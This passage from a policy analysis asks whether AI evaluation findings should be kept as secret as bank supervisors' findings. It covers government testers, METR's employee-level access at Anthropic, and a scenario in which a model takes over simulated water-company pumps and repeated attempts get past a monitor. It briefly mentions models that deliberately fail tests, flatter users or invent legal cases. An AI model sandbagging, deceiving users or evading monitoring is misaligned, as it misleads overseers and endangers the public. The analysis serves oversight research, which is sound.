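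| UK AISI | UK AISI, and the developer for most findings | UK AISI, which names models | Unclear for developers; UK AISI withholds methods and sensitive details | Voluntary agreements, British freedom of information law |
| GAO | GAO | GAO | No developer | GAO's duties to Congress |
| Third-party evaluators such as METR | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator, within its contract | The developer, if the contract requires its approval | Contract |
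| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluator and the company | Whoever the agreement allows | The company, unless the agreement says otherwise | The agreement with each company |
| Developers testing their own models | The developer | The developer, which must publish a summary in California | The developer, for anything the law does not require | SB 53; the RAISE Act from 2027 |
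| European Commission | The Commission and its experts | The Commission, within Article 78; the developer for its own results | The Commission, to protect the interests listed in Article 78 | The AI Act, EU law on access to documents |

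## Whether AI evaluation findings should have the same status

To give AI evaluation findings the status of confidential supervisory information (CSI), a legislature would have to both require government testers such as CAISI to keep their findings secret and prohibit developers from disclosing the findings about their own models. American law imposes both restrictions in banking, whereas European law leaves banks free to disclose their supervisors' findings. A good argument for keeping testers quiet may therefore not justify keeping developers quiet.

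### What stands behind secrecy in banking

| | United States (Federal Reserve) | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of secrecy | The Board of Governors owns the finding | A duty on the supervisor and its staff | A duty on the regulator and anyone who gets the information from it |
| Who may agree to release | The Board | The supervisor, within a closed list of exceptions, and sometimes the foreign supervisor that supplied the finding | Whoever supplied the information and whoever it concerns |
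| Whether the bank may repeat it | Only with permission, apart from sharing with staff, advisers and a few others | Yes, as far as Article 53 is concerned | Yes, for information that it supplied and that concerns only itself |
| When secrecy ends | No fixed date, though the OCC and the FDIC propose 25 years for their own findings | Normally after five years for business secrets, but not necessarily for a supervisor's methods | When the information lawfully becomes public |
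| What the public sees anyway | Enforcement orders, stress test results, quarterly finances, and a report after a costly failure | Industry totals, stress test results, and large banks' capital requirements | Summaries that reveal nothing about a particular firm, among other things |
| Power to compel repairs | MRAs, then binding orders | Binding measures and extra capital | Binding requirements on the bank's business |

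In all three systems, a secret finding can still change what a bank does, because a binding order may follow. The public never hears about the weakness but benefits if the bank fixes it. SVB's supervisors had the power to issue such orders, though they used their powers too slowly. CAISI has no such power, so if it finds a dangerous capability and keeps the finding secret, nothing happens unless the developer or another part of government decides to act. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, so secrecy harms the public less there.

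Banks also publish a lot of information about themselves, even though examination findings are secret. A careful reader could have estimated SVB's bond losses from its accounts. AI developers publish no comparable standard figures, and nobody can work out from a system card whether a model could hack a power station. Outsiders can test a model only after its release and with its safeguards in place. A secret AI finding is therefore more likely than a secret bank finding to be the only good evidence on its subject.

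### Who proposes bank-style supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes a system modelled on bank supervision. A legislature would require companies to submit to supervision if they wanted to do certain things, such as train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees. They would start by spreading good safety practices between developers, and if they found serious risks they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should give officials this much discretion only where no other kind of regulation would work, and that frontier AI is such a case.

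In his summary, Wills treats confidentiality mainly as a security problem, because an agency that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. The summary does not cover who should own the supervisors' findings or who could publish them.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. A supervisor inside the company would read the full record. The public would read a summary confirming that the record exists and stating who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it, and what happened. The evidence and the objectors' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. If anything else was withheld, the supervisor would report why and for how long. A government could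 classify a record's contents but not the fact that it existed.

Their supervisor could also stop a developer from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting autonomous agents operate outside an isolated test environment. They think a contract could create this power at first, but only a law could make it last. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the idea.

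Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American bank supervision also began by contract. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumours spread about them. It published what it found and suspended or expelled banks that failed. So supervisors have sometimes thought publication was the best way to calm depositors, as the government did with the 2009 stress tests.

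*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on private auditors with deep access to developers' secrets. Auditors and developers could publish summarised or redacted reports, and would give the full versions to the developer's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Developers can currently have substantial influence over the scope, timing and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The paper also recommends that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

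None of these proposals appears to include the CSI rule itself, under which the government would own a finding and forbid the developer to repeat it. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest, since the supervisor they propose would keep the evidence, but they want the public to learn more than it does now.

Anthropic has borrowed banking's idea of a resident examiner without the secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the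 models' architecture.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic by default, whereas a bank examiner's findings stay secret unless someone with authority releases them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

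These terms don't extend to evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, who do narrower work and need its approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR itself was still publishing work under older terms five days after the announcement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They said that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had not changed their conclusions after its comments. This suggests a developer can hold a veto without abusing it, but nobody outside would see a review that the developer had blocked. The same problem applies to OpenAI's right to approve METR's GPT-5 report.

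### The case for secrecy

A developer that expects a tester to publish may show the tester less or refuse testing. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could leak trade secrets.

But Anthropic later gave up its veto over METR in return for a limited right to redact, so at least one developer did not need complete secrecy to grant access. If a legislature made access compulsory, as Wills proposes, developers would also have less room to bargain. Testers would still depend on researchers to mention worries that nobody had thought to ask about. Rosenbacke and colleagues would protect those researchers by hiding their names, which seems more precise than hiding the finding.

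None of this justifies stopping the developer from speaking. A developer won't hide a problem from a tester for fear that the developer itself will publish it, so a ban on repeating findings could make only the tester more candid. For example, a tester who suspects, but can't yet prove, that a model failed a test on purpose might leave this out of her draft if the developer could publish the draft beside a mocking rebuttal. A rule that protected drafts would address this while leaving the developer free to discuss the final report. Judge Weinstein drew a roughly similar line in the Franklin case, where he released the examination reports but let the OCC withhold its internal papers.

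Some findings also contain details that criminals could use. The same is true in banking, where a report that a bank installs updates slowly could help a hacker. Redaction can often remove these details, as Judge Contreras thought it could in the HSBC report and as it did in the GAO's chatbot tests. A tester can usually state what a model did without explaining how to make it do so.

Redaction works less well when the conclusion itself would help attackers. If a government announces that one model is much better than its rivals at attacking factories, attackers learn which model to use or steal. The danger is greater once the model is on sale, because more people can reach it. It also depends on whether the developer can fix the problem. A monitoring system might stop most attacks through a company's own website, but the company cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded.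 The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay publishing some conclusions, but not to make secrecy the general rule, because it doesn't apply to a finding that a model flatters its users or invents legal cases.

Testers also need to hide their questions from developers. The CSI rule would not do this, because it keeps a report from outsiders but not from the bank. UK AISI already withholds its full methods from developers. It could also publish 50 questions from a set of 500, which would let outsiders judge the quality of the test while keeping the other 450 usable. The developer would still have to learn enough about each failure to fix it, so some leakage of the hidden questions is unavoidable.

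The best argument for restricting what developers disclose is that they might quote only the good results. Say a government tests a model in five areas and finds a serious problem in one of them, cyber security. The developer could truthfully advertise that the government had found no serious problem in chemistry, biology, persuasion or fraud, and leave out cyber security. A bank cannot do this with a CAMELS rating because it is not allowed to reveal the rating.

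Readers would probably make too much of the good results, too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the test settings. A government's name on a clean result could give customers the same false comfort that a published CAMELS rating of 1 might give depositors.

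However, selective quotation could be prevented without secrecy if the tester published its own summary, or if a developer that quoted one result had to publish the others. Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure that includes the scope of the work and the level of confidence, which would make omissions easier to notice. Evaluators can also state whether redactions affect their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR about this.

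Government ownership of evaluation findings would make them easier to share between countries. If UK AISI finds that a model can design a pathogen, it may want to tell CAISI the same day, but it can't if its agreement with the developer requires consent. European bank supervisors avoid this problem through a common duty of secrecy rather than ownership, so a treaty or a clause in the testing agreements could also allow sharing. The United States would probably need a new law, because CAISI has no equivalent of FOIA Exemption 8. Unless CAISI could classify the material, it might struggle to promise a foreign institute that a FOIA request would fail. Such promises are also hard to undo. In Leopold, the government kept a ten-year-old report secret because of what it had promised foreign regulators.

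### The case against secrecy

The oldest reason for bank secrecy, the fear of a run, does not apply to AI models. If customers read that a model is dangerous, some will stop using it and the developer will lose revenue, but losing users doesn't make the model more dangerous.

A developer with large debts might face something more like a run by its investors. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and a bad finding could make it harder for such a company to raise money. But investors normally expect to bear such risks, and securities law exists partly to ensure that they learn of bad news. It would be odd to hide a safety problem from the public to protect a company's financing.

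People outside the company may also bear the harm. If a bank fails, its insured depositors get their money back, whatever they knew about the bank. If a model encrypts a hospital's records for ransom, the hospital may never have dealt with the developer, and no public insurance fund will automatically repay it. With a warning, the hospital could disconnect old machines or install updates. Such precautions usually make things slightly better for its neighbours, whereas a depositor who withdraws money to protect herself makes things worse for the other depositors.

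A defender of secrecy could answer that the government should warn hospitals privately. Private warnings would work fairly well for a few large electricity companies but badly for thousands of small clinics, because a secret shared that widely would soon leak, and officials are likely to warn the best-connected organisations first.

A more basic objection is that AI evaluators can't order repairs. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works because supervisors don't depend on a bank's goodwill for their pay, can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately act. National banks do pay for their examinations, but they can't withhold payment over a finding they dislike. Mild criticism is effective because the bank knows what may follow. An AI evaluator with a desk, access and a right to publish can apply comparable pressure only through publicity, which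 a secrecy rule would prevent.

Developers sometimes fix what testers find without being compelled to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI found in their safeguards. Those repairs also helped the companies. It is less clear whether a developer would act if the only adequate repair were to postpone a release for six months while a competitor went ahead. Legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed, either. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. But a tester that could neither compel repairs nor publish its findings would be in a worse position than the Swiss regulator.

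Secrecy also makes it easier for a tester to become too lenient without anyone noticing. Beim found such leniency inside the New York Fed, and Segarra had to make secret recordings before many people paid attention. The same could happen in AI, because developers can pay much more than governments, as Wills acknowledges, and they choose most of their private evaluators.

The most obvious worry is evaluators' financial ties to developers. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. More than 100 researchers signed a letter saying evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier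 developers or accept payment that depends on what they find.

Small evaluation teams also have to rely more on the developer to tell them where to look. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

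Rules on rotation, pay and later employment can reduce all these pressures, and none requires publishing findings. But published findings let outsiders check whether the rules are working. If an evaluator calls five models safe and two of them cause serious incidents, customers can give its later findings less weight. They could not do this under the CSI rule, because they would not know which models the evaluator had called safe.

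Publication also affects testers, though. After 1989, bank regulators relied more on signs that anyone could see in a bank's accounts. AI testers who expect public criticism may likewise prefer to rely on standard benchmarks rather than an experienced researcher's concern about a strange conversation. This is a reason to let testers keep their working notes confidential, and to give the developer more detail than the public gets.

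The ban on repeating a finding would cause the most trouble when a developer wanted to warn people. If CAISI discovered that a model on sale would help plan attacks on trains, the developer would need the government's permission to tell its customers what CAISI had found. The White House, which paused CAISI's public reports in June, might well control that decision. The developer could still discuss its own tests, as a bank can discuss its own audits, so the ban would most restrict what it could say about dangers those tests had missed. The First Amendment objection to the banking rule would also be stronger here, because a warning about a dangerous product is close to the centre of what the amendment protects.

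Developer control also silences people. OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If the government owned evaluation findings and copied the older American banking rules, an employee who discussed a finding might fear prosecution as well as dismissal. A law protecting contact between employees and evaluators would encourage more candour than giving either developers or the government control of the findings.

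### One finding under four rules

Imagine that a developer sends a model to a government testing institute on 1 March and plans to release it on 31 March. The institute cannot delay the release. On 10 March its staff find that the model takes control of a simulated water company's pumps in 8 of 20 attempts, and on 12 March they send the developer a full report. The developer adds software that watches for attacks. When the institute repeats the test on 25 March, the model succeeds once in 20 attempts.

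The developer has cut the success rate from 40% to 5%, which sounds reassuring. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The attacker therefore has roughly a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. (The real figure could be lower if the monitoring software blocked the attacker's account after a few failures, or higher if she learned from them.)

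The rule determines who learns this and when. Under the last two rules in the table, the institute may also warn people in confidence.

| Who learns of the finding | Regulator ownership | Developer consent | Published summary | Secrecy for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 12 March | 12 March | 12 March | 12 March |
| A foreign testing institute | When the institute chooses | When the developer agrees | Before release, in confidence | Before release, in confidence |
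| Water companies | When the institute chooses | When the developer agrees or warns them itself | By 31 March | By 8 June, or earlier in confidence |
| Customers and the public | If the institute chooses | If the developer chooses | 31 March, without the method | 8 June, without the method |

Under regulator ownership, the developer can show the report to its engineers, and to contractors who promise to keep it secret, but cannot mention it to customers. On 31 March the developer publishes a system card that describes its own tests. If those tests missed the attack, the developer may truthfully write that they revealed no serious cyber risk, and this will mislead readers. A law against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, like California's, could then conflict with the secrecy rule. The rule has the advantage of letting the institute warn water companies and foreign governments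 without asking the developer, but the institute can also decide to warn nobody, and few people would be able to object.

If disclosure requires the developer's consent, a conscientious company can warn everyone on 12 March. A company preparing to sell shares might wait for the second test and announce that its new software had blocked 19 of 20 attacks. The announcement would be true, but without the company's permission the institute could not add the 64% figure, or even share it with its counterpart abroad. The institute could refuse to test the company's next model, but would then lose access to it. If consent were required only for a few predefined kinds of secret, as in METR's agreement with Anthropic, the result would be much closer to a published summary.

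If the institute publishes a summary, the developer might first have ten days to correct factual errors and propose redactions. On 31 March the institute reports both test results, explains what a 5% success rate means against a persistent attacker, and says that it has withheld the method because criminals could use it. The developer has known since 12 March that the summary will appear on release day, so it has a strong reason to make a better repair or postpone the release. Attackers will also read the summary, and a water company with old pumps may need several months to protect them, so it would want a private warning well before 31 March.

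A summary tied to release also never has to be published if the developer cancels the release but keeps using the model internally. The institute could prevent this by publishing on release or after a fixed number of days, whichever comes first.

If the institute keeps the finding secret for 90 days from 10 March, it publishes on 8 June. The water companies have more time to act on a confidential warning, and the developer has more time to improve its software. But customers use the model for 69 days without knowing about the problem. If the developer hasn't fixed it by June, it will probably ask for an extension. The institute could require a written reason for any extension, as American bank regulators must have when they delay publishing an order, and announce the delay publicly. Otherwise, repeated extensions could gradually make the secrecy permanent.

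A 90-day limit suits AI much better than the 25 years that bank regulators have proposed, because developers change their models so often. It still fails if the developer lets anyone download the model on 31 March. Users can run their copies without the monitoring software, so the success rate may return to 8 in 20, and the developer can't recall the copies. When the institute publishes in June, it will be ten weeks too late to keep attackers from getting the model.
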